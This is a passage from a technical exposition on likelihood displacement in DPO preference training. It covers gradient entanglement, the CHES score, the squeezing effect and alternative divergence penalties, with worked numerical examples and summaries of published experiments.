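Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, call this freedom likelihood underdetermination, and locate its source by splitting the loss in two. The split rests on the identity log σ(Δ) − log σ(−Δ) = Δ. For a pair in which a proportion p of judges prefer y+, it turns the loss into

−(p − ½) · Δ + KL( fair coin ‖ coin with bias σ(Δ) ) + ln 2

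The first part is a preference term, which rewards a larger gap. The KL part is a regulariser, which is zero when the gap is zero and grows as the gap moves away from zero in either direction. The regulariser does not depend on p, so it needs no preference labels.

This form shows why the reference model can fail to keep the margin Δ finite. The preference term pushes Δ up with a constant force of p − ½. The regulariser pushes it down with a force of σ(Δ) − ½, which grows with Δ but never reaches ½. If p is 0.75, the forces balance at Δ = ln 3. If the only recorded label favours y+, then p is 1 and the upward force is ½, so no finite Δ balances it.

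The full loss penalises a fall in the log-probabilities of both y+ and y−. Its regulariser averages over all pairs of responses that the source of the data could produce, so the penalty grows as the gaps between these two responses and all the others grow. The usual implementation computes the regulariser only on the labelled pairs, where an equal fall in both log-probabilities doesn't change the penalty. The preference term doesn't prevent the fall either, because its gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are equal and opposite.

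Since the regulariser needs no labels, one can restore it to all responses while estimating the preference term from the labelled ones. Guo and colleagues prove that any optimum of this repaired loss has a constant C with the following properties:

- π(y)/π_ref(y) = C for every response that the data omit or rate as average;
- π(y)/π_ref(y) > C for every labelled response with an above-average winning rate;
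- π(y)/π_ref(y) < C for every labelled response with a below-average winning rate.

For a prompt with a single pair, this rules out displacement at the optimum. The ratios must average 1 when weighted by the reference probabilities, and the preferred response has the highest ratio, so it must be more likely than under the reference model.

The theorem assumes that an optimum exists, which is a serious restriction. The regulariser has strength α and averages over a distribution μ. At an optimum, its pull on each labelled response must equal the push from the labels, and the pull cannot exceed α/2. For a single pair, counting a response as tied with itself, the push on y+ is 1/(8μ(y+)). If μ(y+) is 10^−100, which is ordinary for long text, an optimum exists only if α exceeds 10^99. The full regulariser also cannot be computed, because it covers every possible response, so the practical method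 built on this theory treats all unseen responses as one.

### Would a different penalty help?

KL belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which all have the form

D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · f( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), with f(1) = 0

KL is the case f(t) = t log t. Replacing it with another suitable f gives a loss like DPO's, but with the derivative f′ applied to the probability ratio instead of the logarithm. Pipano and colleagues ask which choices of f protect preferred responses. They first show that, for every choice of f, penalising only the responses that appear in the dataset for a prompt gives exactly the same loss as penalising every possible response.

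The reason lies in how the derivation uses the penalty. At the best policy, moving a little probability from y− to y+ must bring no gain, which gives

r(x,y+) − β f′( π(y+|x)/π_ref(y+|x) ) = r(x,y−) − β f′( π(y−|x)/π_ref(y−|x) )

This equation gives the reward difference used in the Bradley-Terry model, and it involves only the two labelled responses. Any penalty on other responses has dropped out. Minimising the DPO loss therefore solves the intended problem, but it equally solves one in which moving probability to unseen text is not penalised.

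The truncated problem has bad solutions. Suppose that f is minimised at some c ≤ 1, and that some unseen response has at least as high a reward as the responses in the dataset. The second assumption is mild when the dataset has only two responses per prompt. Then the best policy gives every response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. If it gave one of them more, moving the excess to the unseen response would shrink the penalty without lowering the expected reward.

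For KL, the penalty term t log t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, is lowest at t = 1/e. Both the preferred and the dispreferred response must therefore lose at least 63% of their probability. When the penalty is summed over all responses, positive contributions from other responses always outweigh a negative contribution from one. The truncated sum omits those other responses, so lowering the probability of a labelled response is rewarded rather than penalised.

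A 63% loss of probability is a fall of only one unit in log-probability, much less than the falls researchers have measured, but it is the minimum. The exact solution for KL lowers a response's log-probability by 1 + d/β, where d is the highest reward among unseen responses minus the response's own reward. If d is 1, the fall is 11 units at β = 0.1 and 101 units at β = 0.01.

To avoid a forced fall, f must have its lowest point at 1 or above. Pipano and colleagues call such functions displacement-resistant. They also require f′(t) to go to −∞ as t goes to zero, since otherwise the best policy might give a labelled response zero probability and the derivation would fail. The candidates compare as follows:

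| f(t) | Lowest point | f′(t) → −∞ as t → 0 |
|---|---|---|
| t log t (KL) | 0.37 | yes |
| ½(t − 1)² + t log t | 0.57 | yes |
| ½(t − 1)² | 1 | no |
| ½(log t)² | 1 | yes |

Only the last function meets both conditions. In experiments with it, preferred responses still lost probability on average, though less than under DPO. Pipano and colleagues acknowledge that they proved their condition is necessary but did not prove that it is sufficient, and that their analysis covers optimal solutions but not the course of training.

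The truncated problem shows why the condition is insufficient. When the lowest point is at 1, the bound stops labelled responses from rising above their reference probabilities but not from falling below them. With ½(log t)², d = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy still displaces a labelled response, to 17% of its reference probability, though this is far better than the 0.002% under KL.

The new function does not remove the degenerate minimisers either. With one label per pair, the loss goes to zero whenever f′ at the dispreferred response goes to −∞ while f′ at the preferred response stays finite. This requires the dispreferred response's probability to go to zero, but the preferred response's probability can settle at any positive value, however small.

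## Why does a training step lower the preferred response?

The loss has many minimisers, and the one a run approaches depends on how gradient descent moves the model's parameters. We can see the basic mechanism in a single step on one pair.

### Gradient entanglement

Let g+ denote ∇log π(y+|x), the direction in parameter space that raises the preferred response's log-probability fastest, and let g− denote the corresponding gradient for the dispreferred response. A DPO step moves the parameters by C · (g+ − g−), where C is positive and equals the product of the learning rate, β and the pair's weight.

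To a first approximation, which is good for small steps, each log-probability changes by the inner product of its own gradient with the step. The inner product ⟨a, b⟩ of two vectors is the sum of the products of their entries. It is large when both vectors are long and point in similar directions, and ⟨a, a⟩ = ‖a‖² is the squared length. The changes are therefore

Δ log π(y+) ≈ C · ( ‖g+‖² − ⟨g+, g−⟩ )

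Δ log π(y−) ≈ C · ( ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g−‖² )

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues use the term "gradient entanglement" for this dependence of each response on the other's gradient. The half of the step that raises y+ contributes ‖g+‖² to the first line. The half that lowers y− acts on the same parameters, so it also changes y+, by −⟨g+, g−⟩. If the two gradients are similar enough that ⟨g+, g−⟩ exceeds ‖g+‖², the step lowers y+.

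Subtracting the second line from the first gives the change in the margin, C · ‖g+ − g−‖², which is never negative. The step widens the margin whatever happens to the two responses separately. There are three cases:

- If ⟨g+, g−⟩ is smaller than both squared lengths, the preferred response rises and the dispreferred one falls.
- If it lies above ‖g+‖² and below ‖g−‖², both fall.
- If it lies above ‖g−‖² and below ‖g+‖², both rise.

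An example of each, with changes in units of C:

| ‖g+‖² | ‖g−‖² | ⟨g+, g−⟩ | Preferred | Dispreferred | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 | +9 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 | +3 |

A training step cannot lower the likelihood of the preferred response while raising that of the dispreferred one. The inner product of the two log-likelihood gradients would have to exceed both of their squared lengths, and therefore the product of their lengths, which is impossible.

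A single step makes the preferred response less likely when the cosine of the angle between the gradients is greater than ‖g+‖/‖g−‖, which is the earlier condition divided by the gradients' lengths. Since a cosine is at most 1, this requires the dispreferred gradient g− to be longer than g+. The two gradients must also point in similar directions. The learning rate and β don't appear in the condition because they change the size of the step but not its direction.

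The formulas describe plain gradient descent on one pair. Developers usually train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each parameter, and every batch contains other pairs that also change the likelihood of y+.

### Why the gradients point the same way

The two gradients aren't obviously similar, since the responses compete for probability. When each response is a single token, this competition can make the gradients dissimilar. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues analyse a model in which only the last layer is trainable and M tokens are equally probable. If h is the vector that the network computes from the prompt, the inner product of the two gradients is −‖h‖²/M and each gradient has squared length (M−1)/M · ‖h‖². The preferred token therefore gains C · ‖h‖² in log-probability, and the dispreferred token loses the same amount.

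Longer responses can share tokens. Suppose the preferred response is "Positive sentiment" and the dispreferred one is "Negative sentiment". The training step raises the probability of "sentiment" in the preferred response and lowers it in the dispreferred one. These effects cancel only if they are equally strong.

The gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the logits is 1 − p for the token itself, where p is its probability, and minus the probability of each other token, so it is small when p is close to 1. Suppose "sentiment" has a probability of 0.9 after "Positive" and 0.6 after "Negative", with one alternative word taking the rest, and treat both contexts as adjusting the same two logits. The gradients are (0.1, −0.1) and (0.4, −0.4), with squared lengths of 0.02 and 0.32 and an inner product of 0.08. The training step follows the first gradient minus the second, so, per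 unit of step size, the log-probability of "sentiment" changes by 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06 in the preferred answer and by 0.08 − 0.32 = −0.24 in the dispreferred one. Both fall because "sentiment" was less probable in the dispreferred answer, which made the gradient there larger.

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove a general version for responses that differ in one token somewhere in the middle. In their simplified model, tokens before the difference keep the same probability, the differing token becomes more likely in the preferred response, and every later token becomes less likely. The total fall grows with the length of the shared ending. The proof assumes that the tokens in this ending are more likely after the preferred token than after the dispreferred one. Under the reverse assumption, the same calculation shows that the ending would become more likely in both responses.

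By contrast, tokens in a shared beginning have the same context in both responses, so their gradients are identical and cancel. The step can still change their probabilities, because these depend on parameters that it adjusts. If the beginning is long, this side effect can outweigh the gain at the differing token and move the probabilities of both responses in the same direction.

To test the role of shared tokens, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, with the correct label as the preferred response and the opposite label as the dispreferred one. They varied only the wording around the label:

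- With the label alone, the preferred response became more likely, and the cosine between the gradients quickly turned negative.
- With "sentiment" after the label, the preferred response became less likely and the cosine was positive.
- With "sentiment based on my judgement" after it, the fall and the cosine were both larger.

They also compared gradients token by token in a longer sentence. The cosine similarity between the gradients for "positive" and "negative" was below zero. It was much higher for identical tokens, and close to 1 for some. The cosine for a whole response therefore averages over a few tokens that express the preference and many that do not.

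This experiment supports the trend more strongly than it supports the exact condition. In both runs with a shared ending, the measured gradients satisfied the condition for the preferred response's likelihood to rise, but it fell. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose. Another possible reason is that the condition ignores effects between different tweets.

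The gradients are much more alike on ordinary data. For the TL;DR summaries, their cosine stayed between roughly 0.8 and 0.9 in both Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. At a cosine of 0.85, the preferred response's log-probability falls once the dispreferred gradient is 18% longer than the preferred one. Despite the similar cosines, the two log-probabilities drifted upwards in Mistral and downwards in Llama. High similarity makes the log-probabilities move together, and the difference in gradient length determines whether they rise or fall.

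### Why the dispreferred side tends to dominate

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues observed that the dispreferred gradient often has the larger norm. Several papers trace this imbalance to the loss. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin and colleagues, 2024) differentiates the loss with respect to two ratios, x₁ = π(y+)/π_ref(y+) and x₂ = π(y−)/π_ref(y−). The ratio of the loss's sensitivity to x₁ to its sensitivity to x₂ is x₂/x₁. Both x₁ and x₂ start at 1, so the sensitivities are equal at first. Once the margin has grown, x₂ is smaller than x₁, and the loss is more sensitive to the dispreferred response's ratio.

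Feng and colleagues, who ran no experiments, derive this last step by assuming that x₁ has risen above 1, which is false when displacement occurs. Their conclusion still holds, because x₂ is below x₁ whenever the margin exceeds the reference model's.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, obtain the same result for the probabilities themselves. Suppose that the reference model gives each response a probability of 0.1, β is 0.1, and training has lowered only the dispreferred response. The sizes of the two derivatives are then:

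| π(y−) | Derivative with respect to π(y+) | Derivative with respect to π(y−) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10^−3 | 0.39 | 39 |
| 10^−10 | 0.11 | 1.1 × 10^8 |

As π(y−) goes to zero, the first derivative vanishes and the second goes to infinity for any β below 1. Yan and colleagues infer three tendencies, which they call the 3D-properties:

- a drastic drop in the likelihood of dispreferred responses;
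- degradation into response suppression, in which training loses its ability to raise preferred responses and merely pushes down the others;
- dispersion of probability to responses outside the dataset.

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, also blame the dominant influence of dispreferred responses on the loss.

This argument has a gap because it treats each probability as a quantity that training can set directly. Training changes parameters, and ∇π = π · ∇log π, so when the derivatives are converted into a parameter update, the factor π cancels the 1/π that made the second derivative so large. The result is the DPO gradient, in which g+ and g− have equal weight. *AdaDPO* (2026), which proposes a correction for the imbalance, describes standard DPO as balanced in log-probability and unbalanced only in probability. It also treats the imbalance and likelihood displacement as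 distinct problems. In an appendix, Yan and colleagues likewise find that the gradients on individual tokens' logits are of similar scale for the preferred and dispreferred responses.

Their explanation of why reward models don't have this problem confuses units in the same way. They point out that a reward model's loss is equally sensitive to the two rewards, but the DPO loss is also equally sensitive to its two implicit rewards.

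A more direct reason for the imbalance is the difference in length between the two gradients. In the two-word example, the squared length of a token's gradient is 2(1 − p)², which is 0.02 for a token with probability 0.9 and 1.62 for one with probability 0.1. So the dispreferred response's gradient can lengthen as training makes its tokens less likely, at least until changes elsewhere in the network offset this. The preferred response's probability may rise at first, while the two gradients are similar in length, and fall later.

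*Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a training run in which the preferred response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the dispreferred response's falls throughout. According to the paper's analysis, the update depends on both responses' initial probabilities and on how their gradients align.

### The toy model and the real models

Yan and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a small network with 4 prompts and 10 possible responses. Four of the responses were preferred for one prompt each, four appeared only as dispreferred responses, and two never appeared in the data. The eight responses in the data each started with a probability of 0.12. The preferred responses became more likely in the early epochs and less likely later, as the probabilities of the dispreferred responses fell by dozens of orders of magnitude and the two unseen responses became more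 likely.

Yan and colleagues then lowered some of the initial probabilities to 0.02 to imitate off-policy responses. When both responses started at 0.12, the effects were mildest and the probability of the best response peaked at about 0.6. They say the toy model exaggerates the effects because it is trained on the same pairs for up to 2,000 epochs.

Their experiments on real models used mathematics problems. For on-policy pairs, Baichuan2-33B wrote eight answers to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst, which left 5,826 pairs after filtering. Off-policy pairs used the dataset's own solution as the preferred answer, an answer from the weaker Qwen1.5-7B as the dispreferred one, or both. The table gives the change in average log-probability per token for the 33B model after one epoch, and the share of its answers to test problems that GPT-4 gave full marks. That share was 44.5%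 before training.

| Preferred answer from | Dispreferred answer from | Preferred | Dispreferred | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model | −0.003 | −0.004 | 47.5% |
| Dataset | The model | +0.158 | −0.073 | 44.2% |
| The model | Qwen | +0.002 | −0.313 | 44.5% |
| Dataset | Qwen | +0.057 | −0.078 | 46.6% |

Preferred answers lost probability only in the first row, and the fall was tiny. The 13B model, trained on the same answers, showed changes in the same directions, but its fall in the first row was larger, at 0.050 per token, or 10 units for an answer of 200 tokens. So one epoch of training did not generally lower the probability of both responses, although the third property would suggest that it does. The data that did lower both produced the best model. Entanglement may explain the fall, because two answers by the same model are likely to have much in common.

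The results support the first property better. The dispreferred answer moved further than the preferred one in seven of the eight runs. The exception is the second row, where the preferred answers started much less likely than the dispreferred ones (−1.43 per token against −0.35). A larger gradient on the preferred side would explain this, but the 13B model had a similar starting gap and its dispreferred answers moved six times as far.

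Yan and colleagues also plotted the two derivatives during on-policy training. The derivative for dispreferred answers grew, while the one for preferred answers hardly changed. Because these are derivatives with respect to probability, their formula guarantees that the ratio between them grows with the margin.

### One prompt and one token

Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because preferred responses also lost probability in the one-prompt, one-token experiments by Razin and colleagues described earlier. Each model had one epoch of SFT on the preferred words before DPO. For other combinations of model and words, the average probability of the preferred token before DPO and at its lowest point was:

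| Model | Preferred and dispreferred | Before | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | 0.96 | 0.27 |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 |

Earlier work offered several explanations, including limited model capacity, interference between pairs in a large dataset, responses with many tokens, and the initial SFT. The preferred response can become less likely without any of these. An 8-billion-parameter model can hardly lack the capacity to learn one word for one prompt, and Razin and colleagues found similar drops in likelihood in models without prior SFT.

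In the single-token result of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, the preferred token always becomes more likely. The experiment appears to contradict this, but their model keeps the vector h fixed, whereas training a real network also changes h.

### What happens when the embedding moves

Razin and colleagues build their theory around this movement. They call the hidden embedding of the text so far h. The matrix that turns h into logits contains a vector W_z for each token z, called the token's unembedding, and the token's logit is ⟨W_z, h⟩. They treat the hidden embedding of each possible beginning of a text as parameters that training adjusts directly, and ignore the layers that compute it. They also assume a learning rate so small that training becomes continuous.

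For a single pair of one-token responses, let p+ and p− be their probabilities, W+ and W− their unembeddings, and W̄ the average unembedding of all tokens, weighted by probability. In compact form, the theorem is that log π(y+) changes at a rate proportional to

⟨W+ − W̄, W+ − W−⟩ + (1 − p+ + p−) · ‖h‖²

The second term comes from training the unembeddings and is never negative, but the first, which comes from moving h, can be. DPO moves h in the direction W+ − W−, which raises the logits of all tokens whose unembeddings point that way. If the unembeddings of the likely alternatives point that way more than W+ does, the preferred token loses probability to those alternatives.

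Here is a small example with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors, in which "No" is preferred to "Never" and h = (−0.55, 1.10):

| Token | Unembedding | Probability | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 4) | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Never | (4, 4) | 0.2 | −7.7 |
| Yes | (−4, 0) | 0.2 | +9.8 |

"No" and "Never" have similar vectors with the same large second entry, which cancels in the difference between them, (−2, 0). Moving h along this difference changes the logits of "No", "Never" and "Yes" by −4, −8 and +8. The probability-weighted average change is −2.4, so "No" drops by 1.6 relative to the average. Training the unembeddings offsets only 0.9 of this drop, so "No" still becomes less likely. The margin between "No" and "Never" grows, which lowers the loss, but "Yes" gains the most.

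If h stays fixed, the first term disappears and "No" gains 0.9. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token never loses probability when h is fixed, which agrees with the result of Yuan, Zeng and colleagues.

Expanding the first term shows that a large inner product ⟨W+, W−⟩, meaning that the model represents the two tokens similarly, favours a fall in the preferred response's likelihood. So do likely alternative tokens whose unembeddings align with W+ − W−.

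### What other pairs add

Although one pair is enough, more pairs can make displacement worse. Razin and colleagues extend the single-token theorem to a dataset of prompts with one pair each. A second prompt x′, with preferred token a and dispreferred token b, changes log π(y+|x) by an amount proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden embeddings, multiplied by

[1 if y+ = a] − [1 if y+ = b] + π(b|x) − π(a|x)

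The inner products were positive for every pair of prompts they checked in one part of their dataset, so the sign of this expression usually determines the effect. It is negative if the second pair contradicts the first by having y+ as its dispreferred token. It can also be negative when the pairs are unrelated. Suppose "Sure" is the preferred token for x, and "Yes" is preferred to "Never" for x′. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.30 and "Never" 0.01 in reply to x, the expression is −0.29. Training on x′ makes "Yes" more likely for similar prompts, including x, and this takes some probability from "Sure".

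### From single tokens to the CHES score

For responses of many tokens, the theorem has an additional part that depends on the hidden embeddings along each response. Let h+_k be the embedding from which the model predicts the k-th token of y+, and h−_k the same for y−. If the responses differ from the first token onwards, log π(y+) falls faster the larger this quantity is:

Σ_k Σ_j α−_kj · ⟨h+_k, h−_j⟩ − Σ_k Σ_j α+_kj · ⟨h+_k, h+_j⟩

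The first double sum compares every position in the preferred response with every position in the dispreferred one, and the second compares the preferred response with itself. Each coefficient α lies between −2 and 2 and is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at the two positions. A prediction error is a vector with 1 for the actual token and 0 for all others, minus the model's probabilities. The full theorem also includes single-token terms for the first tokens of the two responses, and a non-negative term that pushes the preferred response's likelihood up.

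The two double sums come from computing ⟨g+, g−⟩ − ‖g+‖² for the unembedding matrix alone. The theorem therefore restates gradient entanglement, with the inner product written out using the model's internal vectors.

Computing all the coefficients would require the full probability distribution at every position. Razin and colleagues found that they are mostly positive across several models and datasets, and set all of them to 1. The double sums then collapse into the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score:

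CHES(y+, y−) = ⟨ Σ_k h+_k , Σ_j h−_j ⟩ − ‖ Σ_k h+_k ‖²

To calculate the score, one runs the model over both responses and adds up the hidden embeddings of each. The score is the inner product of the two sums minus the squared length of the preferred response's sum. If the preferred response's sum is (3, 1) and the other's is (5, 2), the score is 17 − 10 = 7. If the other's is (1, 2) instead, the score is 5 − 10 = −5. A higher score predicts a larger fall in the preferred response's likelihood. The score depends on the model as well as the text, so the same pair can score high for one model and low for another.

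Setting the coefficients to 1 discards information about the model's confidence. If the model predicts a token of y+ with probability 0.99, that token's coefficient with itself, which is the squared length of its prediction error, is at most 0.0002. CHES gives this position the same weight as one where the model was badly wrong. It also does not reflect whether the two responses contain the same token at a given position, except through the effect on later embeddings.

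The score is also sensitive to response length. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, over 99% of the inner products between hidden embeddings of different responses are positive, so each extra token in the dispreferred response tends to raise the score. If all embeddings were the same vector of length 1, the score would be n+ · (n− − n+), where n+ and n− are the numbers of tokens in the preferred and dispreferred responses. A preferred response of 100 tokens and a dispreferred one of 150 would then score 5,000, and swapping them would give −7,500. Razin and colleagues therefore define a length-normalised version, which divides the first term by n+ · n− and the second by n+².

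The theory gives the direction of change at one moment and assumes that every beginning of a text has an independent embedding. A real network computes all of these embeddings with the same weights, so a step that moves one of them moves many others. Despite these simplifications, when Razin and colleagues trained models on subsets of UltraFeedback with different CHES scores, the preferred responses lost more log-probability on the subsets with higher scores.

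## Where does the lost probability go?

The probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt add up to 1, so when the preferred and dispreferred responses both become less likely, others must become more likely. These other responses are usually missing from the training data, and there are too many to check one by one. Three theoretical accounts make different predictions about which responses become more likely, and each uses a model much simpler than a real network.

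### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, begin with only half of the DPO step, the half that pushes the dispreferred response down. Suppose a model picks one output from a fixed list, and training adjusts the logits directly. A step of size s that lowers log π(y−) has two effects:

- the logit of y− falls by s · (1 − p(y−));
- the logit of every other output i rises by s · p(i).

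The rise is proportional to the output's current probability, so outputs that are already likely get the biggest boost. Here is a step of size 1 in a model with four outputs:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| After a step against D | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| After a step against A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.023 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.016, yet A's rises by 0.096. The remaining 0.080 comes from B and C, which the step did not target. Their logits rose by 0.12 and 0.06 while A's rose by 0.80, so their probabilities fell. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. The step against A raises the probability of all three other outputs, as one would naively expect.

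For a small step, an output i other than y− gains if

p(i) > Σ_j p(j)² − p(y−)

In the example, the threshold on the right-hand side is 0.64 for a step against D, and only A's probability exceeds it. For a step against A, the threshold is −0.14, which every output's probability exceeds. Squeezing is stronger when the model is confident, because the sum of squares is then close to 1. A large p(y−) lowers the threshold, so squeezing is weaker when the dispreferred output is likely. If all outputs are equally likely, the threshold is zero and the lost probability spreads evenly.

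Ren and Sutherland prove that a step of any size against y− lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. They describe the other effects as general trends, which they illustrate with a simulation of 50 outputs, a few of them fairly likely. A step against the most likely output moved probability from it to three other likely outputs and left the rest almost unchanged. An equally large step against an output with a probability of about 10^−5 raised the probability of the most likely output and lowered the probabilities of all the others, including the three that had gained before.

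### Why off-policy pairs should be worse

Off-policy dispreferred responses probably contain tokens that are unlikely under the model being trained. Reducing the probability of these tokens resembles the step against D. An on-policy response is sampled from the model itself, so most of its tokens are fairly likely.

Averaging over many samples makes the difference clearer. If the model draws y− from its own distribution, output i is the one pushed down with probability p(i). Its logit then changes on average by s · p(i) from the boosts minus s · p(i) from the direct pushes, which is zero. Single steps still squeeze, but they cancel out over many samples. (In DPO a judge picks the worse of two samples, so the cancellation is only partial.)

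The contrast between on-policy and off-policy pairs is less sharp for real text. Many tokens in an off-policy response are easy to predict from the words before them, so the squeezing comes mainly from the few surprising ones. On-policy pairs can also become more like off-policy ones during training. Training keeps lowering the probability of the dispreferred response, so later steps push down tokens that are already unlikely, though the pair's weight also shrinks.

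In the mathematics experiments by Yan and colleagues, preferred answers lost probability only in the fully on-policy runs, which does not match the expected pattern. But those runs were short, and the reported changes cover only the two answers in each pair, whereas squeezing mostly concerns other responses.

### What falls and what rises in real models

To see what happens outside the pair, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two small Qwen1.5 models. They used 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 5,000 from UltraFeedback. For 500 of the training prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of up to 14 kinds of response, including:

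- the preferred and dispreferred responses;
- ChatGPT's rewrites of each, some keeping the meaning and others keeping only the form;
- the preferred answer to a different question;
- an unrelated English sentence;
- the words of the preferred response in random order.

Their theory splits the effect of one training example on another response into three factors: the model's current error on the training example, the similarity between the gradients of the two texts, and the softmax's redistribution of probability. The probability of a paraphrase should therefore move in the same direction as that of the original, but less.

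During SFT on the preferred responses, those responses became steadily more likely. The probabilities of their paraphrases, the dispreferred responses and unrelated sentences rose a little at first and then fell, while the probability of the scrambled words fell from the start. Preferred answers to other training questions also grew steadily more likely given the tracked prompt, although they were never paired with it in training. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this is one source of hallucination, because a model may answer one question with phrases or facts from its training answer to another.

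Under DPO, the probability of almost everything measured fell. Preferred responses tended to gain probability briefly before losing it, and they lost it more slowly than their paraphrases did. Dispreferred responses lost probability faster than their paraphrases. Paraphrases of preferred responses also lost less than paraphrases of dispreferred ones, so DPO's upward push on preferred responses and downward push on dispreferred ones both spread to similar text. But these pushes do not readily explain why unrelated responses also lost probability, and much faster than they had under SFT at the same learning rate.

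Ren and Sutherland found that the lost probability went to the model's most likely tokens. At each position in the preferred response, they gave the model the prompt and the response's preceding tokens, and recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token. The sum over positions rose from −113 to −63 within eight epochs of DPO. For a 100-token response, that would raise the typical top token's probability from 0.32 to 0.53. By comparison, SFT raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves from −130 to −90.

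The measurement takes the model's most likely token at each position, but these tokens do not form a text that the model would write, because each prediction follows the preferred response's earlier tokens rather than the model's own choices. It therefore shows that the model became more confident in its most likely token, but not which complete responses became more likely. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration could make a model repeat phrases. They show examples of repetitive output but do not report how common it was.

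Squeezing should also be stronger after longer SFT on the preferred responses, because this makes the model more confident and eventually makes dispreferred responses less likely. Ren and Sutherland ran DPO after zero, one and ten epochs of SFT, and the likelihood of the tracked responses fell faster after longer SFT. When they included both responses of each pair in the SFT data, a remedy discussed later, the model's top choices gained less probability during DPO.

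### Restoring the other half of the step

The calculation with four outputs leaves out the half of the DPO step that raises the preferred response. Razin and colleagues object that this changes the result. Raising y+ lowers the logit of every other output i by s · p(i), which exactly cancels the increase from lowering y−. The full step therefore raises the logit of y+ by s, lowers the logit of y− by s, and leaves the other logits unchanged.

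If C is preferred to D in the example, a full step of size 1 changes the four probabilities to 0.73, 0.11, 0.15 and 0.007. This raises the probability of the preferred output and lowers that of the most likely output. The preferred token never loses probability while the hidden embedding stays fixed, so squeezing alone doesn't explain likelihood displacement in this setting.

Ren and Sutherland acknowledge the cancellation but point out that it requires both pushes to act in the same context. Two long responses have different contexts after their first differing token. From then on, the downward push on the dispreferred response is not offset by an upward push on a preferred token in the same context, so squeezing can occur.

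This answer is plausible, but the experiment tests it only indirectly. Ren and Sutherland measured the model's top choices along the preferred response, whose probability DPO directly pushes up. If squeezing made the model more confident there, the effect must have spread from the contexts of the dispreferred response through shared parameters. The upward push may also have contributed, since the model's top choices also became more likely during SFT, though more slowly.

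### Which tokens gain when the embedding moves

Razin and colleagues include both halves of the step and let training move the hidden embedding h. As explained earlier, DPO then moves h in the direction W+ − W−, the preferred token's unembedding minus the dispreferred one's. For a single pair of one-token responses, their theorem on the remaining tokens states that log π(z) changes at a rate proportional to

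⟨W_z, W+ − W−⟩ + c

where c is the same for every token z outside the pair. The tokens whose unembeddings align best with W+ − W− therefore gain most in log-probability. Nothing in the formula requires them to be similar in meaning to the preferred token.

Suppose three tokens have the following two-dimensional unembeddings. The last two columns give the inner product of each with W+ − W− for two different training pairs:

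| Token | Unembedding | "No" preferred to "Never" | "Yes" preferred to "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 0) | 0 | −6 |
| Never | (2, −1) | −1 | −7 |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1 | +4 |

When "No" is preferred to "Never", the large first entry they share cancels, as in the earlier example, leaving the direction (0, 1). This direction is at right angles to the vector for "No", so moving h along it raises the logit of "Yes" but doesn't change the logit of "No". The logit of a spelling variant of "No" with the same vector wouldn't change either, so the variant would become less probable relative to "Yes".

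When "Yes" is preferred to "No", the direction is (−3, 1), which points towards "Yes" and away from both negative words. Variants of "Yes" would then gain the most probability, so any displacement would be benign.

The table shows only the effect of moving h and leaves out the separate boost that the preferred token gets from training the unembeddings.

Razin and colleagues split W+ − W− from real models into a component along W+ and a component orthogonal to it. The orthogonal component was longer for every model and pair they report, which explains how probability can reach tokens unrelated to the preferred one. But a long orthogonal component doesn't predict a catastrophic outcome, because these pairs include "Yes" over "No", where the displacement was benign.

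### No, Never and Yes in three models

The one-prompt, one-token runs by Razin and colleagues, described earlier, also show which tokens gained probability. Each prompt asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and each run lasted 100 DPO steps. The table lists the notable gains and treats words that differ only in capitalisation or spacing as the same.

| Model | Preferred, dispreferred | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
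|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes, No | Yes | – |
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | No | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes, No | Yes | – |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | No | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | Yes | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | Sure | Maybe, No, Never |

When the preferred and dispreferred tokens had opposite meanings, the notable gains in probability went to variants of the preferred token. When they had similar meanings, tokens with the opposite meaning gained as well. The size of the fall in the preferred token's probability does not show whether the fall was harmful. The largest fall, from 0.99 to 0.03 for "Yes" in Llama-3-8B, was benign, while a smaller fall in Gemma, from 0.65 to 0.44 for the preferred answer "No", shifted probability to "Yes".

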